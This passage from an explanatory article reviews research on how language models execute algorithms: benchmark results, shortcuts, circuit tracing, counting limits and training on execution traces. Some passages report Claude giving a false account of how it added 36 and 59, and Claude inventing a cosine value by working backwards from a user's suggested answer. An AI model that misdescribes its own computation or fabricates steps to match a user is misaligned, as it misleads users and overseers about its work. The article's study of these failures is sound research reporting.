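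The GPT-4 that Zheng and colleagues used had a context window of about 8,000 tokens. A thousand steps at 10 tokens each would not have fit, so a model with that window could solve three nested loops only by finding a shortcut. La Malfa and colleagues report that GPT-4 did take shortcuts. On the deeply nested loops, it wrote less than Llama 3 70B and was right more often, apparently because it recognised a pattern in the results. It did worse when they told it to simulate every instruction.

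The instructions also differed. Zheng and colleagues described each algorithm in English and told the model when to print its current values and which step to go to next. When they gave GPT-4 the same algorithms as Python code, with the same inputs, its average accuracy fell from 100% to 65%. It still got every bubble sort right, but it failed every time on Floyd–Warshall, a shortest-path algorithm with three nested loops. With Python code, the model has to work out which line comes next, and nothing in the code makes it write down its current values.

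All 26 algorithms are well known, which may have helped GPT-4. But the Python versions are much easier to find online than the researchers' English instructions, so if GPT-4 had been relying on memorised text, it should have done better with the Python. Zheng and colleagues also checked the intermediate results for five of the algorithms, and GPT-4 got all of them right with the English instructions, so it was evidently carrying out the steps. On four other algorithms that needed heavier arithmetic, such as trigonometric functions, it followed the instructions but filled in wrong numbers and scored zero.

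### Recognising a routine instead of running it

A model can produce a sorted list without following any sorting algorithm. When La Malfa and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 sorting programs and lists of up to 40 numbers, it wrote much less for long lists than for short ones, yet its answers for lists of 40 were accurate. They call this "lazy execution" because the model output a sorted list instead of simulating the program. In another test, the list contained the number 58 four times, but the model's answer had it only three times. Bubble sort only swaps numbers, so a faithful simulation would have kept all four.

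The shortcut gives a wrong answer if the program differs from the familiar one. Here is a program that La Malfa and colleagues used, with shorter variable names:

```python
def main(v):
    for i in reversed(range(len(v))):
        for j in range(i):
            v[j] = max(v[j], v[j + 1])
            v[j + 1] = min(v[j], v[j + 1])
    return v
```

It looks like a bubble sort that puts the largest numbers first. The line with `max` should put the larger of two neighbours on the left, and the line with `min` should put the smaller on the right. But the first of these lines overwrites the left number before the second line reads it, so the smaller number can disappear. This happens with the list 3, 1, 2:

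| Places compared | List after the `max` line | List after the `min` line |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2 |
| Second and third | 3, 2, 2 | 3, 2, 2 |
| First and second | 3, 2, 2 | 3, 2, 2 |

The program returns 3, 2, 2, but anyone who takes it for a bubble sort will answer 3, 2, 1. A sorted list is the right answer only if the input is in descending order, which probably explains why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got every answer wrong on this program. People can easily make the same mistake, and La Malfa and colleagues themselves describe the two lines as a convoluted way to swap two numbers.

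In a more careful comparison, the researchers made a small change to each of five standard algorithms. One algorithm tests whether a number is prime, and its changed version first adds 1 to the number. For the input 7, the standard version returns True, while the changed version tests 8 and returns False. The researchers also replaced the functions' names with neutral ones. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B were accurate on the standard algorithms and much less accurate on the changed ones. The changes didn't make the code longer or more complex, so accumulated small errors are an unlikely explanation for the drop. Telling the models to simulate each instruction and report the trace helped in nearly every case, but only a little.

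Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found a similar habit in *Can Large Language Models Understand Intermediate Representations?* A compiler translates a program into simple, low-level instructions before it produces machine code. The researchers gave models these instructions for 164 small C++ programs and asked which statements about the results were true. The models typically divided a run into five to seven broad stages, such as loading the elements and performing the operations, instead of following the instructions one by one. For a program that deletes all strings of odd length from a list and sorts the rest, the model skipped the deletion.

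GPT-4 judged every statement correctly for 118 of the programs when given the C++ code, but for only 59 when given the low-level instructions. In 35 cases it guessed from the function's name or the pattern of expected results. Even these scores may overstate how often it faithfully executed the code. The statements came from HumanEval's own tests and were presumably all true, so a model could do well by assuming that the program worked.

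Programmers often summarise a group of instructions to save work. This becomes an execution error only when the summary leaves out something that the program does. Unlike a random slip, this error doesn't need a long run. A model that misses the added line in the prime-number test will be wrong about the number 7 after only a few steps.

### Scores in 2026

CRUXEval is now too easy for the best models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both score 99% on it, according to *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026).

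The mistakes that remain on such short programs are mostly about what happens in a particular run. In *Trusting the Tool* (2026), DeepSeek's chat model predicted the outputs of 50 CRUXEval functions with 98% accuracy when it reasoned step by step and 88% when it answered directly. The researchers also checked 1,257 statements from its reasoning on CRUXEval and REval. None of the 337 statements about the structure of the code was wrong. About ten of the other 920 were wrong, and these concerned values such as the length of a list or the number of times a loop repeated.

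Spiess and colleagues tested whether small changes would lower the high scores. They made ten new inputs for each of 684 CRUXEval functions. Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%, but GPT-5.2 fell to 80%, and to 76% when they kept the original inputs and renamed the variables. GPT-5.2 also scored only 76% on the original functions and inputs when the prompt included extra instructions about data types and error messages, so memorisation of the benchmark may not explain the drops. The researchers left the models on their default settings and told them to output only the answer, so the amount of hidden reasoning may have varied. This could explain GPT-5.2's lower scores, and also why the much smaller GPT-5 Nano beat it on the new inputs, with 97%.

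They also counted the decisions in each run, meaning the conditions the program checks in its loops and branches. Average accuracy across 14 models was 59% for runs with at most one decision, 48% for those with 11 to 15, and 34% for more than 27. Most of these models were small. Gemini 3 Pro showed no such decline, and CRUXEval's functions are too short to show where its accuracy would begin to fall.

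*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark with much longer runs. It tested models without tools on 400 cases, mostly contest programs. In each case, the model predicts a program's output for two inputs, one of which leads to a longer run. For the longer run, it must also give the values of several variables at a point inside a loop and again just after the loop ends.

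| Model and reasoning setting | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93% | 77% | 66% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 92% | 71% | 53% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87% | 65% | 36% | 33% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82% | 44% | 17% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46% | 33% | 8% | 13% |

Reasoning makes a large difference, as it did in the running-sum experiment. Longer runs were also clearly harder in the Python cases, where switching to the longer input turned 339 of the high-reasoning models' correct answers into wrong ones and only 26 wrong answers into correct ones. But a longer input also changes the numbers involved and the branches the program takes. When Chen and colleagues compared different programs, adjusting for question type and model, they found no clear tendency for runs with more steps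 to produce more errors.

One of their own examples shows why the number of steps can be misleading. The program loops through a string of zeros and ones, adding a number to a total at each character. The longer input is "01" written 501 times, so the loop repeats 1,002 times, and the amounts added are 0, 2, 2, 2, 4, 2, 6, 2 and so on. Every second amount is 2, and the others go up by 2 each time. Someone who notices this after eight steps can calculate the total as 500 × 501 + 2 × 501 = 251,502, so a model that gets this answer right hasn't necessarily executed 1,002 steps. In the Tower of Hanoi tests, by contrast, the model has to write out every move.

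Shortcuts like this might help explain why models did worse on questions about the values of variables than on questions about the final output. But the questions about variables also require several correct values instead of one output, so lower scores are to be expected anyway.

Some real code is still far too hard for models to trace. Chen and colleagues included 30 inputs for a Python library routine that finds the cheapest way to send goods through a network. The best of the seven settings produced 6 correct answers to 120 questions about the routine, and the others produced none. A single routine is little evidence about library code in general, but *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) also found that models had difficulty with loops. Their success at predicting what loops would do fell from 41% to 20% as the code became more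 complex.

Models struggle with loops partly because they have to keep count of the repetitions. In *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?*, most models became less accurate when the researchers removed the numbers labelling each repetition from the description of a run. Repetitions of a loop can look nearly identical, so the problem resembles models' trouble counting rows of identical items.

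### The knowing-doing gap

Researchers who test models on games have described a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model can state a relevant fact but doesn't act on it. The best-known example comes from BALROG, a 2024 game benchmark that *Agentic Large Language Models* uses as a case study in reasoning. In the dungeon game NetHack, models ate rotten food and died, although they could explain the danger when asked. LMAct, another 2024 benchmark, gave models complete expert games as examples before they played. Many still played badly, and adding more examples often made little difference.

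Failing to act on something the model has learned is usually a different problem from an execution error. A model that has learned that rotten food is dangerous still has to recognize that the food in front of it is rotten and choose what to do instead. It has no list of steps to follow, so its failure is mostly one of planning. The expert games in LMAct don't provide one either, because they show what the expert did but not the rule behind it. When a model miscounts the repetitions of a loop, however, the error is in execution, because the program has already determined every step.

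A knowing-doing gap and execution errors can overlap when a model knows a complete method. One way to tell them apart is to put the method in the prompt as an explicit instruction. If the failure disappears, the model had the knowledge but wasn't using it. By this test, the loops that Su and colleagues saw in Tower of Hanoi look largely like a knowing-doing gap, because a strategy in the prompt helped a different model choose its moves. The failures in the Apple study look more like execution errors, because supplying the algorithm didn't help.

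## What happens inside the model

A model that explains a method correctly and then misapplies it may use different internal parts for explaining and applying. Researchers can look for those parts in the numbers the model computes between reading a prompt and producing a token. They search for a circuit, a small set of parts that accounts for most of the model's performance on a task, and then alter it to see whether the answer changes.

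### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, completes "36+59=". The model uses two paths at once. One estimates that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is about 92. The other determines that the sum ends in 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

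The second path relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums, much like the one children learn. Unlike in the school method, neither path carries a 1. Instead, the rough estimate determines whether the answer is 85, 95 or 105. If this account is right, the answer will still be correct when the estimate is off by almost 5, but a larger error would make the answer wrong by 10.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it said that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people wrote, but learned to add separately, through whatever training adjustments made its answers more accurate.

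The example is weaker evidence about how models execute algorithms than about their inability to report their own computations accurately, which it is often used to illustrate. The answer was correct, so the calculation did not fail. The explanation came after the answer and could not have influenced it. If a model writes out the column method first, that text becomes part of the calculation. The graph that Lindsey and colleagues describe traces how the model produced the answer, 95, not how it produced the explanation. It therefore shows that the explanation is inaccurate, but not which circuit produced it.

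The adding circuit is more general than a memory of particular sums. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. There the model has to predict the year of publication, which is 1959 (the year before the first volume) plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

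### What circuit tracing can establish

The method comes from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. Researchers train a set of components, called features, to imitate the small networks inside the model's layers. Features are easier to interpret than those networks because many respond to something recognizable, such as a number that ends in 6. The set for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. For a given prompt, the researchers draw a graph of which features influenced which others as the model produced its answer.

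The graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, the researchers suppress or swap features in the real model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. The change from 1995 to 1998 is one such test and is good evidence that the feature affects the answer to that prompt.

Showing that nothing else affects the answer is much harder. The imitation is imperfect, and it takes the model's attention patterns as given, so the graph can't explain why the model attended to one number rather than another. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. The evidence that Claude uses the two paths is therefore stronger than the evidence that it doesn't carry, because the method could have missed a carrying circuit.

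### Many rules of thumb

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found something similar using a different method on four open models. They gave a model a problem such as 226 − 68, replaced one component's output with its output for another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how far this pushed the model towards the other answer. In Llama3-8B, the components that mattered accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these problems. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to produce correct answers.

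Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range more likely. Another kind responds when the first number is even. Each rule makes 158 slightly more likely, and together they usually make it the most probable answer. The researchers could match 91% of the important neurons to rules like these. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems.

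The rules also suggest where mistakes come from. On average, more rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, so a shortage of rules did not cause the mistakes. But the rules' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong, so an error seems to occur when the correct answer narrowly loses to another. A model that works this way would get most steps of a long procedure right and occasionally get an easy one wrong, as language models do.

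One limitation is that Llama3-8B reads every number up to 1,000 as a single token. The column method needs separate digits, so a model that reads numbers digit by digit may work differently, as Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge. Transformers can add exactly. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small transformer only on addition and verified its whole algorithm, including the rare cases. Training on general text tends to produce rules of thumb, but the architecture doesn't make them unavoidable.

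### Why the middle digits of a product are hard

In multiplication, the rules have to draw on many more digits. Here is how the column method produces the last four digits of 3,147 × 5,626, which is 17,705,022:

| Place | Products of digits | Their sum | Carried in | Total | Digit written | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7×6 | 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| Tens | 7×2, 4×6 | 38 | 4 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
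| Hundreds | 7×6, 4×2, 1×6 | 56 | 4 | 60 | 0 | 6 |
| Thousands | 7×5, 4×6, 1×2, 3×6 | 79 | 6 | 85 | 5 | 8 |

The four products in the thousands row use all eight digits of the two numbers, and the 6 carried in depends on the six products above. If someone forgets to carry the 4 from the units, the tens total drops to 38, so only 3 is carried to the hundreds. The hundreds total then drops from 60 to 59, so only 5 is carried to the thousands, and the thousands digit becomes 4 instead of 5.

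Let aᵢ and bⱼ be the digits of the two numbers being multiplied, counted from the right starting at 0. The total in column k is the sum of all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k, plus the carry from column k − 1. Its last digit goes into the answer and the rest is carried. The total in column k − 1 therefore gives a model everything it needs from the columns to the right to compute column k.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, compared two small transformers, each with two layers, that had to multiply four-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. One trained only on problems and answers, and got less than 1% of products right. The other also trained on written steps, which the researchers gradually removed, and got 100% right.

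The first model quickly learned the last two digits and the first digit of the answer, and later the hundreds digit. It never learned the four digits in between. The units digit depends on only one product, and the first digit depends mostly on the rough size of the two numbers. A middle digit depends on many products, and a model that gets nine out of ten of them right will often still write the wrong digit. That probably explains why training stalls, since getting a few more products right barely improves the model's predictions until nearly all of them are right.

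The successful model's first layer multiplies pairs of digits and stores the products at earlier positions in the text. Its second layer collects the products needed for the next digit of the answer. The researchers could read the column totals far more accurately from this model's internal numbers than from the other model's.

Both models had the same design, so the architecture could hold a solution that training failed to find in one of them. A 12-layer model trained on answers alone also stayed below 1% accuracy. This doesn't show that size never helps, since Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model with 2 billion parameters reached 95%.

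*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues instead that the long-range dependencies come from writing numbers in a single row. If the products are laid out on a grid, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters can multiply. People use a similar layout when they stack the rows in long multiplication. The paper describes a chain of thought as a partial remedy, because it spreads the work over more steps but is still a single row of text.

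### How models lose count

Counting identical items is a simpler test of whether a model can hold a state internally. In the counting study described earlier, Dai and Fan tested each model once on a row of every length, starting with the shortest. A model's counting capacity is the length beyond which its answers are usually wrong.

Counting fails suddenly. Accuracy typically falls from above 80% to below 20% as the row grows by only a tenth of the model's capacity. If the error rate per item were constant, a row with 20% accuracy would be about seven times as long as one with 80% accuracy. Beyond the model's capacity, many answers are round numbers with no clear relation to the true count, and others miss it by a fixed amount, such as 100.

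In the first version of *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan proposed that a model has a limited stock of count-like internal states, "analogous to counting on fingers", and guesses when the stock runs out. Their main evidence from inside a model came from Gemma 3 27B. The value along one direction in its activations rose steadily with the count until about 27 items, where the model made its first error. The pattern then broke down, and the model began to answer 60 for rows of various lengths, and later 100.

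The current version drops the comparison to fingers, which several of its results fit badly. In six open models, the early layers still held a weakened signal of the true count past the limit, but in the last layer the signal had reversed and fell as the count rose. So some of the information survives but the later layers fail to turn it into the right answer, which is different from running out of states. The limit also depends on what the model counts, whereas a person has ten fingers whatever they are counting. One leading model could count letters up to 89 when commas separated them, but only up to 19 when section signs (§) did.

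Gemini 3.7 Flash made the most revealing errors. In one set of tests, 32 of its 47 wrong answers past the limit were exactly 100 too low, and the last digit stayed correct even in the longest rows. The pattern remained when the model was asked to answer in words or as separate digits, so it did not lose the hundred while writing out the final number. This looks a little like Claude's addition, where separate paths produce the size and the last digit. But Gemini writes a chain of thought before it answers, and the error may have happened there.

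Dai and Fan also tested whether the models use the signals that researchers can read. Changing the readable count at the end of the prompt almost never changed the answer. Replacing the internal numbers for the last 8 to 12 items with those from a row of a different length had more effect. When more items followed, gpt-oss-20b continued exactly from the other row's count in 10 of 13 tests, while two other models did so in fewer than half. So a number that researchers can read inside a model may play little part in its answer. This may also be true of the column totals in the multiplication study.

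The replacement had a similar but weaker effect when Gemma 4 26B had to track objects that swapped places. Its answers moved towards the other state in 28 to 59% of questions, compared with 13 to 39% after a dummy edit. With reasoning turned on, however, the model went back over the list of swaps in its chain of thought and undid the change in 38 of 39 cases. The written list let it rebuild the correct state after the edit had altered its internal numbers. A list of Tower of Hanoi moves can help in the same way, but a row of identical letters can't.

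The evidence that other tasks use the same limited capacity as counting has weakened. The first version of the paper reported that reasoning and coding questions disrupted counting more than irrelevant text of the same length. In the later version, one extra task seemed to lower two models' capacity by 28% and 36%, but the effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the test five times. Only one extra task per model still had an effect, and for Gemini 3.7 Flash that effect was hard to distinguish from the effect of a longer prompt.

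Models also lose count in pictures. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro could count up to about 150 dots with 80% accuracy, and they usually undercounted larger numbers. It is less clear whether losing count limits useful work. Dai and Fan found that, across 24 models, those with a higher counting capacity could also complete longer tasks in tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, even after an adjustment for general ability. However, they found this relationship by searching through 66 benchmarks, and they treat it as a hypothesis.

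### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

A model can execute a procedure by writing out its steps only if its chain of thought is part of the calculation, not just an account written alongside a hidden one. *How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested whether the chain of thought plays this role, using a puzzle adapted from Tower of Hanoi. The two models tested, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, both answered correctly about 95% of the time at high reasoning effort.

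The researchers found six main patterns in the models' reasoning, including spotting an analogy, searching systematically, and working strategically as a person might. In the strategic passages, the models often checked their own work. When the researchers edited these checks, correcting mistaken ones made the final solutions more accurate, and introducing errors into correct ones made them less accurate. If the models had calculated their answers independently of the written text, the edits would have made no difference.

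Each layer of these models contains many small networks, called experts, and only a few of them process any given token. The researchers also found a small group of experts that strongly affected whether the model checked its work, and they could use these experts' outputs to make it do so.

The study is good evidence that the text of a chain of thought matters, especially the checks. It doesn't show that every line matters, or that models follow the standard Tower of Hanoi algorithm. A mix of analogy, strategy and search is closer to problem-solving than to running a fixed procedure. The 95% result also doesn't show that these models can handle long lists of moves. In the experiment by Igbinedion and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b originally solved only 3.3% of ordinary seven-disk puzzles.

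Other studies also found that the text usually has an effect. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, conclude that in multi-step arithmetic, models work out the results as they write. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) found that a chain of thought affected the answer even when it left out a hint that had influenced the model. But according to *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, reasoning models draw on remembered answers alongside their written reasoning, and which dominates depends partly on the subject.

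A model sometimes invents the steps it writes. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and told it that the user had got 4. Claude can't calculate that cosine internally, so its circuits worked backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5 to get 0.8 as the supposed cosine. When the problem needed the square root of 64 instead, Claude got 8 whatever answer the user suggested. Models are therefore more likely to invent a step when it is too hard for them. The steps of Tower of Hanoi and column addition are easy, which is a reason to expect their written traces to be mostly genuine.

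### Are stating and executing separate?

Zhang argues that models use separate processes to describe a method and to carry it out, and calls this "computational split-brain syndrome". Zhang gives three reasons. First, a model learns one representation of a token from all its uses, so numbers keep associations unrelated to arithmetic. Second, the small networks in each layer can't multiply exactly, so they memorise answers. Third, training rewards a model for predicting both descriptions of a method and its results, but doesn't make the description guide the calculation.

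Some appealing evidence supports the first part. When Zhang asked LLaMA-2-7B to continue "9.11 is a", its continuations included words like "day" and "tragedy", while those for "9.9 is a" included "number" and "decimal". These associations could help explain why a model gets the comparison of 9.11 and 9.9 wrong. But they would mislead the model within a single calculation, much like a rule of thumb that supports the wrong answer, so this account doesn't require a separate pathway for explanations.

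The second part sets too high a standard for the networks. A model doesn't need to compute a product exactly, only to make the right digit more probable than the other nine. The small model in the multiplication study did this for four-digit numbers, which form 81 million possible pairs, and its circuits combine products of digits rather than look up whole answers. Zhang could reply that this model was trained only on arithmetic, which avoids the mixed associations of ordinary text. That is a fair point about how general models learn, but Zhang would then have to drop the claim that the architecture makes exact work impossible. Claude also uses the same addition feature in sums and citations, which is hard to reconcile with the view that such models can't form stable circuits that work across subjects.

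Zhang also tracked the internal state of LLaMA-2-7B across its layers on ten additions and ten multiplications. The state gradually became more similar to its final form, which Zhang takes as a sign of pattern-fitting, but a model that carried out an exact algorithm over several layers could show the same gradual change. The evidence that explanations and calculations occupy separate regions comes from t-SNE plots, which reduce data with thousands of dimensions to a picture and can distort distances. Zhang acknowledges that these plots may miss relevant structure and that the analysis leaves out models with tools or reasoning aids.

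The addition example is the best support for the third part. Claude's explanation of carrying evidently didn't come from observing its own circuit, and the abilities to explain addition and to do it probably developed separately. Similarly, few people can say how they know that 6 and 9 make 15. But a description can still guide a model's work, and often does when the model has it in its text and follows it, as GPT-4 did with the English instructions of Zheng and colleagues.

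Most of the other findings fit a simpler account, in which a model has one set of imperfect circuits and each step has some chance of going wrong. The rules of thumb Nikankin found fail when their support for the right answer is slightly too weak. The multiplication model failed because it never learned to compute the middle digits, not because it had learned a method it couldn't use. Counting comes closest to a split between knowing and doing, because information in the early layers doesn't reach the answer, but the break is between two stages of the same calculation. A low error rate at each step also explains late mistakes in Tower of Hanoi, which a complete split would not.

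Researchers could decide between the two accounts by switching off the features that a model uses to explain carrying and checking whether its written additions get worse. They would then switch off the features it uses to add and check whether its explanations get worse. If neither ability got worse without the other's features, the result would support Zhang's claim in a way that plots can't.

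## Training models to execute procedures

Programmers publish a lot of code but rarely write down each step it takes when it runs. A model trained on public text therefore sees many programs but probably few complete traces, which would give it far more practice at writing algorithms than at carrying them out. If this explanation is right, training on traces should make a model better at execution but not much better at writing code.

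In *CWM* (2025), Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team reports an experiment that comes close to testing this. The team ran Python programs and recorded the values of the variables after each line, producing traces of more than 120 million functions. They then trained several versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on the same first 6 trillion tokens, varying only the last trillion.

| Data in the last trillion tokens | Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | Fixing bugs in real software (SWE-bench Verified) |
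|---|---|---|
| Records of code changes | 44.6% | 18.6% |
| The same, plus execution traces | 73.9% | 18.4% |
| The same, plus traces and records of agents at work | 74.5% | 22.1% |

Training on traces raised output prediction accuracy by 29 percentage points and left bug fixing unchanged. In the WizardCoder comparison described earlier, more training on coding tasks improved program writing but not output prediction. Writing programs and predicting their output seem to depend on largely different training data.

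The idea that a shortage of traces causes the gap in ordinary models is still a conjecture. Training on traces can improve execution even if something else made it weak, and finding out how rare traces are would require counting them in ordinary training text. Textbooks and forum posts contain some worked examples. CRUXEval's functions are also very short, so the gain is little evidence about runs of a thousand steps.

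### From short cases to long ones

Length generalization means learning from short cases and succeeding on longer ones. No training set can include traces of every length, and a model can do well on short cases without learning the general method.

In 2021, Nye and colleagues trained models to write out the intermediate steps of an algorithm in a "scratchpad", a forerunner of chain of thought. *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that scratchpads made addition much more accurate. But even after training on 100,000 examples, a 1-billion-parameter model did badly on numbers longer than those in the examples.

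Zhou and colleagues (2022) put very detailed worked examples in the prompt, explaining every carry, without changing the model's weights. With these algorithmic prompts, the model could add numbers much longer than those in the examples, and it made far fewer errors than with ordinary prompts. Multiplication was harder. When Dziri and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on multiplications with the steps written out, it did very well on the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones. They concluded that the model was matching pieces of calculations it had already seen.

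### Two ways to write out an addition

The wording of a trace can decide whether a model generalizes. Qian and colleagues compared several formats, using examples with at most 5 digits. In one format, every digit has a label. S and T mark the digits of the two numbers, Z marks the carries and R the result, while A stands for the units column, B for the tens, and so on. Here is 47 + 38:

```
S[B] 4 S[A] 7 + T[B] 3 T[A] 8
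S[A] 7 + T[A] 8 + Z[A] 0 = R[A] 5, Z[B] 1
S[B] 4 + T[B] 3 + Z[B] 1 = R[B] 8, Z[C] 0
result: Z[C] 0 R[B] 8 R[A] 5
```

T5, a language model with 220 million parameters, learned this format perfectly for up to 5 digits but got every problem with 6 to 10 digits wrong, even though the format leaves nothing implicit. In one 6-digit problem, it added five columns correctly, then skipped the sixth and wrote the result. In a 5-digit example, the label F appears only on the final carry, just before the result, so T5 had probably learned to finish there. When it was trained on up to 10 digits, it still failed on longer numbers.

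The researchers call the format that did generalize a tutor, because it imitates a teacher pointing at each digit in turn. The model writes a list of actions:

```
lmov, end=F, add, lmov, end=F, add, lmov, end=T
```

The action `lmov` moves a cursor one column to the left, and `end` checks whether the digits have run out (F means false). `add` adds the carry to the two digits at the cursor, writes the last digit of the sum, and updates the carry. For 47 + 38, the first `add` writes 5 and carries 1, and the second writes 8. With 15 examples of up to 5 digits, both T5 and GPT-3 made no errors on additions of up to 30 digits.

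In this format, a longer number doesn't make any single decision harder. When the check is false, the next action is always `add`, whether in the second column or the twentieth. In the labelled format, however, each extra column needs a label that the model has never seen in that role.

However, the tutor also leaves the model with less to do, because the `add` action calls a program and the model doesn't have to work out the sums or remember the carry. This can't be the only reason for the success. In another format, GPT-3 also had a program for adding digits, yet its accuracy still fell as the numbers got longer. It had to copy the digits into each call and sometimes copied the wrong ones. The cursor removes that problem by keeping the model's place. The 100% result therefore shows that a model can learn to choose the next action at any length tested, but not that it can add 30-digit numbers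 unaided.

### Reliable steps, unreliable multiplication

In *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, Ben Slama and Armetta (2026) trained Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, to carry out every step itself when multiplying a 4- to 6-digit number by a single digit. They first trained it on four subtasks: multiplying two digits, adding a carry, picking out a digit, and attaching a digit to the left of a number. They then trained it on 1,800 complete multiplications with every step written in words. The model scored at least 99% on every subtask but only 42.1% on whole multiplications. Without the subtask training, it scored 13.5% on whole multiplications.

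Accumulated errors on the subtasks explain only part of this. Each column takes one product, one sum, one attachment and up to three digit extractions. At the accuracies the researchers measured for these subtasks, the model should get a 6-digit multiplication right about 80% of the time. But in a long trace, it also has to find the right values among many similar lines. It often stopped early, so the researchers had to ask it to continue, up to ten times per problem.

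The training examples may have hurt the model's performance. The published exercise for picking out digits counts from the left, so the third digit of 393721 is 3, but the published multiplication counts from the right, so digit 1 of 5847 is 7. If the rest of the data follows these examples, the model practised picking out digits in one direction and then had to do it in the other direction when multiplying.

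The test used only the sizes in the training data, so it doesn't measure length generalization. Written steps can also be a temporary aid in learning multiplication. In an experiment by Bai and colleagues, a small model stayed accurate after the steps were removed.

### Where training on traces falls short

Meta trained its full model, the 32-billion-parameter Code World Model, on a large number of traces. *Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) tested how long the model could keep a trace correct. The test programs are simple lists of instructions that each rearrange the values of five variables, so the task is the cup problem written in Python. The model's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 instructions.

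Each step in the trace has two parts, the line of code that runs next and the values that result. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at every step, the model got the final values right in 90% of programs with 128 instructions, which works out to about 99.92% accuracy per step. Most failures therefore began with the model getting the next line wrong rather than the values.

The program's lines look very similar, so the model can easily lose its place, as models do in a row of identical letters. This failure is surprising because the program has no loops or branches, and the model only has to copy the next line from the prompt. Training on traces had taught it to update the state well but not to keep its place reliably.

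Text values caused a different problem. They made up 46% of the expected outputs in CRUXEval but 73% of the model's wrong answers. Rahmani attributes this to how text is split into tokens. The characters "-." form a single token on their own, but that token doesn't appear when "a-.-.b" is tokenized, so a search for "-." can fail. When functions that change text were nested, accuracy fell from 75% with two functions to 25% with five. The model made no mistakes with five nested functions on other types of data, although there were only ten tests of each type. Training on more traces may not fix this if tokenization obscures the individual characters.

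### What reinforcement learning adds

Meta's team also measured output prediction before and after reinforcement learning, which rewarded the full model for correct answers in programming, mathematics and software engineering.

| How the model predicts the output | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 67.8% | 66.6% |
| By writing a full trace | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| By reasoning in ordinary language | 83.3% | 94.3% |

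Reinforcement learning substantially improved only reasoning in ordinary language. It seems to have taught the model to make better use of a chain of thought, in which it can go back and check a result. If it had made the individual steps of execution more reliable, the traces should have improved too. Chains of thought are also longer, averaging 1,164 tokens per answer compared with 497 for a trace.

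The sampling settings differed before and after training, so the small differences in the table mean little, but the change in settings is unlikely to account for a difference of 11 points. The result also fits the finding by Sinha and colleagues that reasoning models can ignore their own earlier errors. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning produces length generalization, because the programs are so short.

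### Learning to be an interpreter

*Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a transformer can learn execution from traces. The researchers designed a small programming language, MicroPy, and trained a transformer with 59.5 million parameters on traces of random programs that did nothing useful. No training trace was longer than 128 lines. They then tested the model on programs that people had written, including binary addition and multiplication and a solver for logic puzzles. The longest test trace had 7,552 lines, and the model made no errors in about 225,000 steps.

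Each step either looks something up, such as the value of a variable, or replaces an expression with a simpler one. There are only a few kinds of lookup and replacement, and the training data covered them all, including rare combinations. A model that has learned these steps can run a program it has never seen, just as a person who knows the rules of chess can play through an unfamiliar game.

Software also keeps the text short by deleting the working when the model finishes part of a calculation and keeping only the result. The model's next input contains the program, the current state and the unfinished calls. The total trace was up to 60 times longer than in training, but each input stayed within the same 4,096-token limit. As with the tutor, the model generalized to longer runs because each step looked like a step of a short run.

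Tower of Hanoi should suit this method well. Even with 15 disks, the recursive program never has more than 16 unfinished calls, so the model would need only a short input at each step if the software stored the moves elsewhere.

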